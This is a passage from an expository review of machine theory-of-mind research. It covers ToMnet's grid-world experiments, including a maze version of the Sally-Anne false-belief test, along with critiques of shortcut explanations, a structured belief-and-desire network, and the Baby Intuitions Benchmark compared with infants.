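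They also trained one ToMnet on a mixture of the two species, so it had to infer which species an agent belonged to as well as which action that agent favoured. The first action reveals nothing about the species, because on average every action is equally likely in both. The second action is informative because agents from the α = 0.01 species repeat their first action with probability 0.96, while agents from the α = 3 species repeat theirs with probability 0.25. If the species are equally common, a repeat therefore favours the α = 0.01 species by almost 4 to 1, and two different actions favour the α = 3 species by about 20 to 1. ToMnet learned to make this two-level inference too.

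Rabinowitz and colleagues thought these results were unsurprising, since earlier work had led them to expect that meta-learned networks could approximate Bayesian inference. They wanted to show that reasoning about another agent begins with an inference problem, and that ToMnet can learn to solve one. The experiment is a good check that the character net works, but it doesn't test whether ToMnet attributes mental states, because these agents have none and a perfect observer needs only a count of their past actions.

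### Agents with goals

In the second set of experiments, the agents saw the whole maze and planned the best route through it. Each agent had its own rewards for the four objects, again drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so one object was worth nearly 1 and the others almost nothing. Agents received a penalty of 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall.

Given one complete episode, ToMnet could predict an agent's first move in a new maze, the object it would eventually consume and roughly its route. The researchers then gave ToMnet only snapshots, each showing one position and one move, from zero to ten past mazes. One snapshot is usually ambiguous, because a step to the left is consistent with a preference for any object on that side. Several snapshots from different mazes narrow the possibilities, and ToMnet's predictions improved with more snapshots.

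ToMnet's predictions were better than chance even with no snapshots. For example, it predicted that an agent would move out of a corner, and that an agent with only one object within reach would consume that object. In one maze, ToMnet's input included evidence that the agent preferred the pink object, but the agent could reach only the blue one from one walled-off chamber. ToMnet predicted that an agent in that chamber would take the blue object. This prediction is right because consuming any object ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further moves.

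In the shorter version of their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues compare these results with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. That method assumes that agents act to obtain reward, and calculates which rewards would best explain their actions. ToMnet did about as well, although the comparison favours the older method in one respect, because these agents did plan in the way it assumes. The researchers expected ToMnet to need more training data in such cases, and to be more useful where the assumption is false.

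ToMnet did not have to work out the rewards to make its predictions. But when the researchers limited the agent embedding to two numbers and plotted it, agents that preferred the same object lay close together, even when the network had learned to predict only the next action. So the embedding contains information about the agent's preference. It is harder to say whether ToMnet represents this as a desire or as a tendency to move towards pink things, since the two would look the same in these mazes.

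A third experiment separated agents' preferences from the penalties they incur for moving. For 20% of the agents, the researchers raised the penalty per move from 0.01 to 0.5. An ordinary agent loses only 0.1 on a ten-move detour, which is worthwhile for an object worth nearly 1. An agent with the higher penalty loses 1 on a two-move detour, as much as the best object can give, so it generally goes to the nearest object.

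An observer should learn more about an agent's preferences from a long walk to an object than from a short one. After a single episode in which an agent passed closer objects to reach an orange one, ToMnet predicted that it would head for the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. After an episode in which the agent took the nearest object, a green one, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was nearby. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this to how children weigh costs and rewards together when watching someone act. A simple count of the objects consumed would treat the two episodes as equally strong evidence of a preference, so this experiment is better evidence than the earlier ones that ToMnet takes the circumstances of a choice into account.

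### Three species of trained agent

The next agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and most of them could see only part of the maze. The researchers based them on UNREAL, the agent whose perception Leibo and colleagues tested in Psychlab. The mazes now had an additional object, the subgoal. To get the maximum reward, an agent had to reach the subgoal before consuming its preferred object.

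The agents belonged to three species. Blind agents had a memory but could not see the maze, and received only their own last action and last reward. Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 × 5 squares centred on themselves and reacted to what was in it. The third species had both the window and a memory.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents, ten for each combination of three species and four preferred objects, and tested it on 120 others. Each set was less varied than its size suggests, because it came from only 30 separately trained networks. The researchers produced agents with different preferences by relabelling the objects in a trained network's input, so that a network trained to prefer blue would behave as one that preferred pink. The test networks had different random seeds but the same designs and the same kind of training, so the results don't show how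 well ToMnet predicts unfamiliar kinds of agent.

To measure what each module contributed, the researchers trained versions of ToMnet without the character net, without the mental state net, and without either. The losses on the test agents were as follows (lower is better).

| Modules feeding the prediction net | Next action | Objects consumed | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
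| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

If the action losses use natural logarithms, they imply that ToMnet typically gave the agent's true next action a probability of about 0.33 with neither module and about 0.48 with both. The character net accounted for nearly all of the improvement in predicting which object an agent would consume, which makes sense because the preferred object never changes. The mental state net helped more with predicting the next action, which depends on what has already happened in the episode.

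The researchers also gave the prediction net the wrong embeddings by shuffling them among the agents in a batch. With the wrong character embedding, the action loss rose from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the five actions. With the wrong mental state embedding, it rose to 1.20. The network clearly uses both embeddings. But the mental state embedding may hold a map of the maze. If it does, the shuffling also gave the network a map of the wrong maze, so the higher loss isn't evidence that the embedding contains mental states.

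ToMnet made different predictions for the same new maze depending on the past behaviour it was given. It predicted that a blind agent would continue until it hit a wall and then turn, that a sighted agent without memory would consume objects as it came across them, and that a sighted agent with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal. ToMnet was never given an agent's species or any indication that there were different species.

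At first the researchers could find no pattern in the eight numbers of the character embedding. They then penalised the network for storing more information than it needed. In this version the character net produces a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, q, over possible embeddings, and the loss includes an additional term,

β × D_KL(q ‖ p),

where p is a standard Gaussian that is the same for every agent. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p, and β rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. Departing from p now has a cost, so the network does it only where this improves the predictions.

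Four of the eight numbers matched the standard distribution and carried no information. Of the other four, two represented the species and two the preferred object. For blind agents, the numbers for the preferred object also matched the standard distribution, because an agent that cannot see the objects never reveals which one it prefers.

ToMnet also divided the sighted agents without memory into two clusters. When the researchers compared its predictions for the two, they found that one group explored its mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. These are the classic right-hand and left-hand wall-following rules for getting through a maze. The result is useful whatever one thinks about theory of mind, because a network trained only to predict behaviour helped the researchers discover something they hadn't known about their own agents.

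### A Sally-Anne test in a maze

Rabinowitz and colleagues used the subgoal to give agents false beliefs. Each time an agent stepped on it, the four other objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places at random. An agent with a 5 × 5 window sees two squares in each direction, so it would notice a nearby swap but miss one farther away. If the swap happened entirely out of sight, the agent's memory and next action were the same as if nothing had happened.

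The agents had experienced such swaps during their own training. When an agent returned to where its preferred object had been and found something else, it usually changed course. The researchers describe the agents as competent but not optimal.

For the main test, the researchers used agents with both sight and memory, since an agent without memory keeps no record of where an object was and so cannot hold a false belief about its location. They trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others, giving it four past episodes of each. Because of the relabelling, each group of 40 came from ten trained networks.

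In the hand-built version of the test, the agent first passes its preferred object, which is blue, and sees where it is. It must then move away to reach the subgoal before it can return. The researchers forced every agent along this path so that all of them arrived with the same experience. When the agent reaches the subgoal, a swap may or may not happen. If there is no swap, the best action is to turn back to the left. The researchers could lengthen the path to put the blue object's original location out of the agent's view.

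They measured how much a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

Δπ_L = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap) × 100%.

For example, if an agent turned left with probability 0.8 when there was no swap and 0.2 when there was one, the reduction would be 75%. If the agent had not noticed the swap, the reduction would be zero.

The agent corresponds to Sally, and ToMnet to the child who has watched everything. A swap the agent can't see tests false belief, and a swap it can see is the true-belief control. Each of two simple rules that ToMnet might have learned gives the wrong answer in one of these conditions.

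| Condition | What the agent tends to do | Prediction from "it goes where the object is" | Prediction from "it goes where the object was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | Turn back | Turn back | Turn back |
| Swap in view | Not turn back | Not turn back | Turn back |
| Swap out of view | Turn back | Not turn back | Turn back |

As expected, the agents' probability of turning back dropped sharply when the swap was within two squares and did not change when it was farther away. ToMnet, which was shown every swap, predicted the same pattern, so it was not using either of the rules in the table. But the swaps that an agent missed were also the more distant ones, so this version of the test cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of seeing.

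One hand-built scenario is also too narrow to support a general conclusion, so the researchers repeated the test in randomly generated mazes. They let each agent find its own way to the subgoal and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. They then compared how each episode continued with and without a swap.

To measure how much the swap changed an agent's behaviour, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of action probabilities P and Q, whose average is M, this is

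D_JS = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M).

This measure is zero when the swap makes no difference to the action probabilities and largest when no action is possible both with and without the swap. The researchers calculated it for the agents' real action probabilities and again for the ones ToMnet predicted.

A swap within two squares of an agent often changed what it did next, and a swap farther away did not. ToMnet's predictions also changed more for nearby swaps, but without a sharp boundary at two squares, so it predicted to some extent that agents would respond to changes they could not have seen. This was an error, because all the agents in this test had the same 5 × 5 window and a perfect observer would have known exactly how far they could see. ToMnet did correctly predict that an agent would change course later on, even when the agent had not seen the swap happen.

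The researchers then trained a ToMnet on agents with windows of different sizes. This is a stronger test because whether an agent can see a swap no longer depends on distance alone. An agent with a 9 × 9 window sees four squares in each direction, and an agent with a 3 × 3 window sees only one, so only the first can see a swap three squares away. ToMnet had to infer each agent's window size from its past behaviour. Its predictions differed between the agents in the right direction, which rules out the possibility that it used one fixed distance for all of them.

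A somewhat gradual boundary is reasonable in this case. If an observer assigns equal probability to the agent having a 5 × 5 or a 9 × 9 window, its prediction after a swap three squares away should be halfway between its predictions for an agent that saw the swap and one that did not.

The agents with the smallest windows reacted especially strongly to swaps right next to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that such an agent may lose sight of the object after one more step, so it has to respond at once, while an agent with a larger window can wait. They present this as speculation and did not test it.

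The researchers were most surprised by the result of removing the swaps from ToMnet's training. They used the same agents, which had learned in mazes with swaps, but trained ToMnet on the agents' behaviour in mazes where the objects never moved. On the test with swaps, its predictions showed qualitatively the same pattern as before.

ToMnet could not have memorised how agents behave after near and far swaps, because in its training an object was always where the agent had last seen it. The rules "it goes where the object is" and "it goes where it last saw the object" would therefore have given the same predictions. ToMnet's lower sensitivity to distant changes must have come from watching ordinary behaviour in mazes that stayed the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents that see only part of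 their world. They did not credit the network's design, which they called very straightforward.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that accurate predictions about misinformed agents can arise in this way. An observer could learn how much an agent's surroundings influence it without representing what the agent believes.

### Predicting what an agent would report

The ToMnet in these tests could predict only behaviour, so a belief that did not change an agent's actions would not have affected its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore built a version that also predicts beliefs. To train it, they needed agents whose beliefs they could record.

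The agents had a second output for reporting where they estimated each object to be. At every step, an agent produced an action and a set of probabilities for each object's location, covering 122 possibilities, the 121 squares of the grid and "absent". During the agents' training, the algorithm compared these reports with where the objects really were. An agent saw only part of the maze and couldn't always be right, so it learned to give its best estimate from what it had observed in the episode. If a swap happened out of its sight, it continued to assign higher probabilities to the old locations.

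ToMnet learned to predict these reports. Write b_k(s) for the probability that the agent's report gives to object k being at location s, and b̂_k(s) for ToMnet's prediction of it. The loss is

L_belief = Σ_k Σ_s −b_k(s) log b̂_k(s).

If an agent has missed a swap and still reports a probability of 0.9 that the object is on its old square, ToMnet would incur a large loss by putting nearly all its probability on the object's true square. Training therefore rewards ToMnet for matching the agent's beliefs about the maze, even when they are wrong. ToMnet used the agents' reports only as training targets and made its predictions from only the maze and the agent's actions.

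The network predicted that a swap would change an agent's report if it happened in the agent's view, but not otherwise. It also captured that agents with 9 × 9 windows update their beliefs about more distant objects than agents with smaller windows do, though again with a soft boundary.

When the researchers added the penalty on stored information, the character embedding separated agents by window size and by preferred object. Blind agents and agents with 3 × 3 windows were easy to tell apart, but agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows were not, either because they behaved so similarly or because telling them apart did little to improve the predictions.

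The agent's reported "belief" does not influence its action. The report and the action are separate outputs calculated from the same memory, so altering only the report would not change the agent's move. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the reports as a readout that is not causal. Learning to produce them probably did affect the agents, though, because this training also shaped the shared memory.

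When we say that Sally looks in the basket because she thinks the chocolate is there, we use her belief to explain her action. ToMnet learned to predict both an agent's actions and its reports, but it could do both well without using beliefs to explain actions. The experiment does show that an agent's behaviour and the maze together contain enough information to predict much of what the agent would report.

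### The limits that Rabinowitz and colleagues named

The researchers doubted that their method for predicting beliefs would scale up in its current form. It requires a record of what other agents believe. The researchers could take this directly from their own agents, but people rarely get it from one another. They suggested that people might learn partly from their knowledge of their own mental states, although such data may be biased and noisy. It is also impossible to predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world at once. People can predict beliefs about whatever topic comes up, whereas ToMnet has a fixed set of outputs for five objects.

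All of the experiments took place in small grids, and ToMnet could observe everything in them. People often have an incomplete view when they try to work out what someone else knows, and may need to infer that the other person has seen something they themselves missed. A Sally-Anne test does not involve this problem, because the child knows everything relevant and Sally knows less. The researchers left this problem for future work. They also wanted to see the approach tested in 3D environments, and wanted a network that needed less training data and could recognise other differences between agents, such as whether they are helpful or hostile.

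They did not compare ToMnet's judgements with people's either. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, pointed this out and asked human volunteers to play the observer in a similar 11 × 11 grid. They compared the volunteers with their own model, which predicts an agent's behaviour by retrieving similar past cases from memory, and found that the two agreed well. Their experiment shows that people can serve as a standard in this kind of task, but it does not show how closely ToMnet would have matched them.

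The last limit is that ToMnet only observes other agents. People use their understanding of others to decide how to act, and Rabinowitz and colleagues regarded putting a ToMnet inside an agent that has to deal with others as an important next step. Researchers have since moved in that direction while still using the Sally-Anne test. *ToM2Vec* (2026), a method for agents that coordinate with partners, includes a version of the test in the cooking game Overcooked, where one player puts ingredients in cupboards and leaves, and another player moves them.

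## Whether that network attributes beliefs

When an agent's preferred object moved while the agent could not see it, ToMnet predicted that the agent would carry on as before. The network may have attributed a false belief to the agent. In these mazes, that would mean keeping a record of where the agent last saw each object, separate from where the object is now, and using that record to predict the agent's actions. Alternatively, ToMnet may have learned only regularities of behaviour, such as which parts of a maze tend to affect an agent's next move.

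Rabinowitz and colleagues have some good evidence that ToMnet attributes beliefs. It made much the same predictions when it had seen no swaps in training, so it was not repeating memorised reactions. It also adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see, and one version learned to predict where agents would report an object to be. The main reason for doubt is that the mazes are so simple that rules unrelated to belief might produce the same predictions.

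### Shortcuts in simple worlds

*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers cannot train a network on theory of mind directly, because no task requires it. Researchers instead choose a task that people would solve with theory of mind, and reward the network for succeeding, whether it uses theory of mind or a simpler solution.

Their main example is a task from *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), which adapts an experiment on chimpanzees. A subordinate agent and a dominant one share a grid with some food. The subordinate agent learned to go for the food when the dominant agent was not observing it, and to stay away otherwise. A person might do this by imagining what the dominant agent sees, but the trained agent could have used a rule that combines the positions of the agents and the food with the direction the dominant agent is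 facing.

Such a rule may not be a shortcut. If it correctly determines whether the food is in the dominant agent's field of view, it is a rule about what that agent can see. But if something else also affected the view, such as a screen in front of the food, a subject that understands seeing should take it into account without further training, while a subject with the geometric rule would ignore it. Without screens the two behave identically, which is why it matters that the tasks are so narrow.

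Aru and colleagues also suggest that in a simulated false-belief test, the kind ToMnet took, an observer network could predict where an agent will go from positions and distances, without distinguishing between agents' internal states. They describe such shortcuts as potential and do not claim that any network used them. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares three grid-world versions of the Sally-Anne task, including ToMnet's, all of which change the position of a target. A single rule about positions might pass all three, so passing them all would be weaker evidence of belief attribution than it sounds.

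Aru and colleagues also contrast ToMnet's training with how children learn. Children learn theory of mind in ordinary life, not by practising the Sally-Anne task, which tests a sample of what they have learned. ToMnet was trained and tested in the same kind of maze. Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks, and examining what the networks represent internally. They don't dismiss shortcuts as irrelevant to theory of mind, since people also rely on them, for instance when they are busy with something else.

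ToMnet also needed a lot of training, with most versions going through 32 million examples (two million batches of 16). Mao and colleagues report an objection by Julian Jara-Ettinger, who calculated that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations every day to infer goals as well as a six-month-old does. This is a good reason to think that infants learn differently, but it doesn't show much about what ToMnet had learned by the end.

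Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin make a stronger claim than Aru and colleagues. Their short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes ToMnet-N, an open-source successor to ToMnet that they built. ToMnet-N predicts one action at a time and trains on more varied mazes. It has no mental state net, which they thought encouraged shortcuts. It predicted agents' paths accurately in experiments that included a false-belief test. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this accuracy mostly to pattern recognition and targeted training, since about 10% of the training data was false-belief scenarios.

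Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin may be right about their own network, but they give no accuracy figures and do not compare ToMnet-N with a version trained without those scenarios. Rabinowitz and colleagues made that comparison for ToMnet and found the same pattern of predictions in both versions, so targeted training can't be the main explanation of ToMnet's result. ToMnet-N is also a poor guide to whether ToMnet kept a record of what each agent had seen, because Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin removed the module that read the current episode.

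### A rule about distance

A rival explanation has to account for the result without swaps. One possibility, which the researchers did not test, is that ToMnet learned only that squares far from an agent do not affect its next move. It could have learned this from ordinary behaviour, because an agent cannot react to an object it has never seen, and agents have not yet seen many of the distant objects. On average, then, distant squares are a poorer guide to an agent's next move than nearby ones, whether or not objects ever swap places.

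This rule explains a surprising amount, partly because Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet's prediction after a swap with its prediction for the same maze without the swap. An observer that ignores distant squares makes the same prediction in both cases, so it correctly shows no effect of a distant swap. It doesn't need to know where the preferred object used to be. Even an observer that gave all five actions a probability of 0.2 whenever the swap was distant would get the right score on this measure, although its predictions would be useless.

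The rule also fits the soft boundary in ToMnet's predictions. We would expect an observer that averages over many mazes to learn an influence that fades with distance. If the observer learns a different distance for each agent, the rule also explains the results for windows of different sizes. It can also explain why ToMnet predicted that unseen swaps would change an agent's later path. An agent can reach squares farther away in ten moves than in one, so distant squares should matter more to its later path than to its next move.

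Other predictions, most clearly those of the agents' reports, require the observer to remember where the object was. After a swap out of its view, an agent still reports that the blue object is probably on its old square, though the current maze no longer shows it there. To give that square a high probability, ToMnet must use the object's location from earlier in the episode. It also needs that location to predict that the agent will head for the old square next, though not to predict only that the swap won't affect the agent's next move.

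However, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on the reports themselves, so the result shows only that the network can learn to keep track of old locations when training rewards it for doing so. The ToMnet in the earlier swap tests, which only predicted behaviour, may not have done the same. Nguyen et al. (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, gave an observer network an additional memory for others' past behaviour, which helped especially in false-belief tasks with several steps of change. This suggests that a good record of the past matters more as the tasks get harder.

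Each agent in ToMnet's mazes sees a square window centred on itself, so whether it sees a swap depends on how far away the swap is. Distinguishing the distance rule from belief attribution requires mazes where visibility doesn't depend only on distance. If walls blocked the agents' sight, a swap could be close to an agent but hidden from it, and the two explanations would predict different effects on the agent's next move.

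| Where the swap happens | Distance rule | Belief attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby, in view | Effect | Effect |
| Nearby, behind a wall | Effect | No effect |
| Far away, in view down a long corridor | No effect | Effect |
| Far away, out of view | No effect | No effect |

The observer should again train only in mazes without swaps, so that it can't memorise the answers. It could still learn that walls block an agent's view, for example by watching agents walk past their preferred object when a wall hides it.

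A second test, for memory, would use two episodes in which an agent makes exactly the same moves on its way to the subgoal. The agent passes the blue object on square A in the first episode and on square B in the second. A swap out of the agent's sight then leaves the objects in the same arrangement in both episodes. The current maze and the agent's past moves are now identical, so an observer that uses only these must make the same prediction for both. An observer that attributes beliefs should predict that the agent will head for A in the first episode and B in the second.

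An observer that passed both tests would be tracking where each agent last saw each object. One could still call this a regularity of behaviour, but in a world this simple it is hard to say what else a belief about an object's location would involve.

The cupboard version of the Sally-Anne test in *ToM2Vec* already requires memory, because the cupboards hide their contents and the current scene doesn't show where the ingredients used to be. But the first player always leaves before the second moves the ingredients, so an observer could pass by always naming the cupboards that the first player used. A true-belief control would rule out this strategy.

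### Editing beliefs and desires

Another way to find out whether a network uses beliefs is to change the belief it attributes to an agent and see whether its prediction changes. ToMnet doesn't allow this, because no part of its embeddings is reserved for beliefs. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network with separate variables for beliefs and desires, and forced its predictions to go through them.

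Their simulated pedestrians walk among 24 places, four for each of six activities such as studying, eating and exercising. Each agent has fixed preferences and a fixed belief about whether each place is open. All the places are in fact open, so the only possible false belief is that a place is closed. For each trip, the agent picks an activity and a place for it from those it believes are open, then walks there by a nearly shortest route.

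The network receives ten of the agent's past trips, five recent ones and the current trip so far. It uses the past trips to estimate π̂, the agent's preference for each place. It uses the past and recent trips together to estimate b̂, the probability that the agent believes each place is open. If an agent has stopped going to a café it used to like, for example, it may think the café has closed. The network then predicts the destination:

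scores for the 24 places = h(π̂, b̂, z),

where z is a summary of the current trip and h is a small neural network. Information from earlier trips can affect the prediction only through π̂ and b̂. The simulator supplied the agents' true preferences and beliefs as training targets, but at test the network had only the trips.

Doering and colleagues compared this network with a matched baseline that had the same inputs and training targets but predicted the destination directly from its embeddings. Both trained on 2,040 trips by 15 agents with eight sets of beliefs. The table shows how often each method picked the right destination on 480 trips by the same agents with two new sets of beliefs. The table also includes Bayesian inverse planning, which works backwards from an agent's steps to its likely goal. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

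| Method | After half of the trip | After the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Network with belief and desire variables | 34.38% | 51.87% |
| Matched baseline | 28.47% | 43.61% |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 33.96% | 94.38% |

The whole-trip figures are odd, because by the end of a trip the path includes the destination. Both networks average over all the steps of a trip, which dilutes the last one. The half-trip figures measure prediction better, and there the structured network leads the baseline by about six points. Even this lead is not very reliable. In a further comparison, with five training runs for each network and familiar sets of beliefs, the baseline averaged 25.3% and the structured network 19.6%. Doering and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of their design is that it can be edited, not that it is more accurate.

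Editing the desires worked well. When the researchers replaced π̂ halfway through a trip with the network's average estimate for trips with a different activity, the total probability of the places for that activity rose by about 0.15. It rose by 0.34 when they instead set the preferences by hand so that the agent wanted only those places.

Editing the beliefs had much less effect. The researchers changed b̂ to indicate that the agent believed its actual destination was closed and the other places for the same activity were open. In this simulation an agent never goes to a place it believes is closed, so the probability of the destination should have dropped to zero. It fell by only 0.015 for familiar agents and 0.024 for new ones. When Doering and colleagues accounted for many trips coming from the same agent, only the effect for new agents remained clear.

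The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs. The researchers measured this with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the proportion of places the network marked as "believed closed" that the agent did believe were closed. Recall is the proportion of places the agent believed were closed that the network found. The network's F1 was 33.3%. Doering and colleagues point out that always answering "open" would score 0%, but always answering "closed" is a stronger baseline. Across the eight sets of beliefs, agents believe that 13.5% of places are closed, so always answering "closed" has a precision of 0.135 and a recall of 1. This gives an F1 of about 24%, which is not far below the network's.

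Doering and colleagues suspected the network had too few examples of false beliefs to learn from. When they added sets with more of them, F1 on the test trips rose from 39% to 52%, which they took as support for this explanation. But agents now believed that 29.8% of places were closed, so always answering "closed" would score about 46%. The network's lead over that strategy fell from about 15 points to about 6.

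### Accurate predictions without beliefs

Doering and colleagues also trained a version of their network without the belief variable. Its accuracy in predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's. Removing the desire variable instead made the predictions much worse.

The Bayesian inverse planner has no variable for beliefs either. It starts with how often the agent has visited each place, and then updates these probabilities after every step, using

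P(step to v | destination g) ∝ exp(−β × distance from v to g).

Steps that bring the agent closer to g therefore count in favour of g, and β determines how strongly. The planner has an advantage over the networks because this formula closely matches how the simulated agents walk. But knowing how agents walk, without knowing what they believe, was enough to predict the destination after half a trip about as well as the structured network did.

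Beliefs add so little because an observer needs them only when they are false and change what the agent does. Suppose an agent does all six activities equally often, likes the four places for each activity equally, and wrongly believes that three of the four places for exercise are closed. These beliefs matter only on exercise trips, which are one in six. Even on those trips, a quarter of the time the agent would have chosen the place it believes is open anyway. The false beliefs therefore change its destination on 1/6 × 3/4 = 12.5% of all trips.

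If an observer that ignores beliefs were 10 percentage points less accurate on those trips, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.25 points. With 480 trips and an accuracy of around 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 480) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points, so the loss would be easy to miss. The loss may be smaller still, because past trips already reflect the agent's beliefs. An agent that has long believed a gym is closed has not been going there, so an observer that simply counts visits will not expect it to.

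High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the observer attributes beliefs, because it is almost as likely if the observer ignores them. This is also true of ToMnet, since swaps happened only 10% of the time when an agent reached the subgoal, and the agent could see some of those swaps. ToMnet's average losses mostly measure how well it predicted agents that were not mistaken about anything important, so the swap tests are much better evidence.

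Learning about beliefs can still improve an observer's predictions. In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) adapted ToMnet to learn to attribute beliefs by observing its own decisions, for which its beliefs are known. When the network learned about beliefs while learning to predict others' intentions and actions, its predictions became accurate earlier. The gain was larger for behaviour that depended on an agent's beliefs.

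A more informative test would therefore score observers only on cases where a false belief changes what the agent does. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, these would include the first trips after an agent wrongly starts to believe that its favourite gym is closed. An observer that ignores beliefs should still expect the agent to go to that gym, while one that attributes beliefs should expect it to go to another.

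## Procedures taken from infant and animal research

Infants and animals cannot tell an experimenter where Sally will look, so psychologists time how long an infant looks at an event, offer an ape food that a rival may not have seen, or watch whether a toddler helps an adult who is making a mistake. These procedures need no language, so they suit networks that process video or move around simulated worlds. But an infant needs only a handful of trials in the laboratory, while a network usually needs thousands of training examples before it can take the test, and it may learn the answers from those examples.

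### From looking time to prediction error

In the violation-of-expectation procedure, researchers infer what a subject expected from how surprised it is by an outcome. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Reaching left was the familiar movement, so infants who were only reacting to a new movement should have looked longer at the reach to the right. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

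Familiarisation is the series of repeated trials before the test. In a good design, the unexpected ending looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected ending does, so a subject that learns only the surface pattern will give the wrong answer.

For a network, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. The network predicts each video frame, or each of an agent's moves, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what happens. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, scored each ending by its worst-predicted step:

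surprise = the largest prediction error at any step.

The network gets a pair of endings right if its surprise is greater for the unexpected one, so guessing scores 50%.

Scoring surprise by the worst step can give a different result from scoring it by the average. Suppose the errors are 0.3 at all four steps of the expected ending, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the unexpected one. The unexpected ending is more surprising by its worst step (0.8 against 0.3) but less surprising on average (0.275 against 0.3). Gandhi and colleagues used the worst step because averages consistently gave the networks lower scores. This choice favored the networks, so it makes their failures more convincing and their successes a little less so.

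### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The benchmark's videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test. The table gives some results for a network that predicted the next video frame.

| Test | What an observer should expect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to its usual object, which is now in the other place | 47.6% |
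| Several agents | One agent's preference says nothing about another's | 50.3% |
| Blocked goal | The agent takes the other object only if its usual one is walled off | 74.0% |
| Efficiency | The agent stops making a detour once the obstacle has gone | 99.2% |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that made needless detours before may do so again | 50.1% |
| Tool, no barrier | The agent ignores a key it doesn't need | 99.7% |
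| Tool, blocking barrier | The agent fetches the key only if a barrier blocks the object | 62.9% |

Before the test, the networks trained on about 22,400 simpler episodes, all with expected endings. In some, an agent crossed the grid to a single object, and in others it chose between two objects right beside it. No training episode required the agent to cross the grid to the preferred one of two objects, so a network had to combine what it had learned from both kinds. This is a good way to avoid training networks on the test task, but a network can still learn a shortcut that works throughout the training.

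Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks, all with an agent embedding modelled on ToMnet's. The networks learned the training tasks but failed the preference test. Two of them predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had preferred before. The third scored 26.3%, far below chance, apparently because it predicted that the agent would return to the old location. That rule fits the familiarisation trials, where each object stayed in roughly the same place.

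The high scores in the table also have a simple explanation. A network that predicts agents will take the shortest path to an object will pass the efficiency test and the no-barrier version of the tool test. It will have trouble when the agent has to fetch the key first, and the score did drop in that case.

### Infants on the same videos

Gandhi and colleagues took the correct answers from earlier infant studies, but many of those studies used hands or puppets, and infants might not have the same expectations about shapes on a grid. To check this, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). Each video froze on its last frame until the infant looked away for two seconds or until a minute had passed. The experimenter who timed the looking did not know which ending was on the screen.

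In the main experiment, with 47 to 49 infants per task, the infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks. They expected agents to go to objects instead of locations (p = .049) and to take efficient paths (p = .008). Both results repeated those of a smaller first experiment, so they are more trustworthy than p = .049 alone would suggest. In the other four tasks, the infants showed no reliable difference in looking time.

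Some of the infants' failures may reflect the demands of the tests rather than a lack of the ability being tested. For example, the infants had never handled anything like the key, and in the test with several agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, where it may have held their attention because it was new. But the failures mean that a network could score 100% on the benchmark without resembling the infants who took it.

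Stojnić and colleagues put the infants' looking times and the three networks' prediction errors on a common scale and compared them on all six tasks. The root mean squared error between each network and the infants, a measure of the typical difference, ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised came closer to the infants, with an error of 0.143.

I would interpret that last figure cautiously. Infants' looking times vary a lot, so their average preference on this scale is close to zero, and an observer with no expectations will always score close to them. The measure also penalises a network that has the same expectation as infants but more strongly, as happened in the efficiency task. The preference task gives clearer evidence of a difference, because the infants expected the agent to go to the object and none of the networks did.

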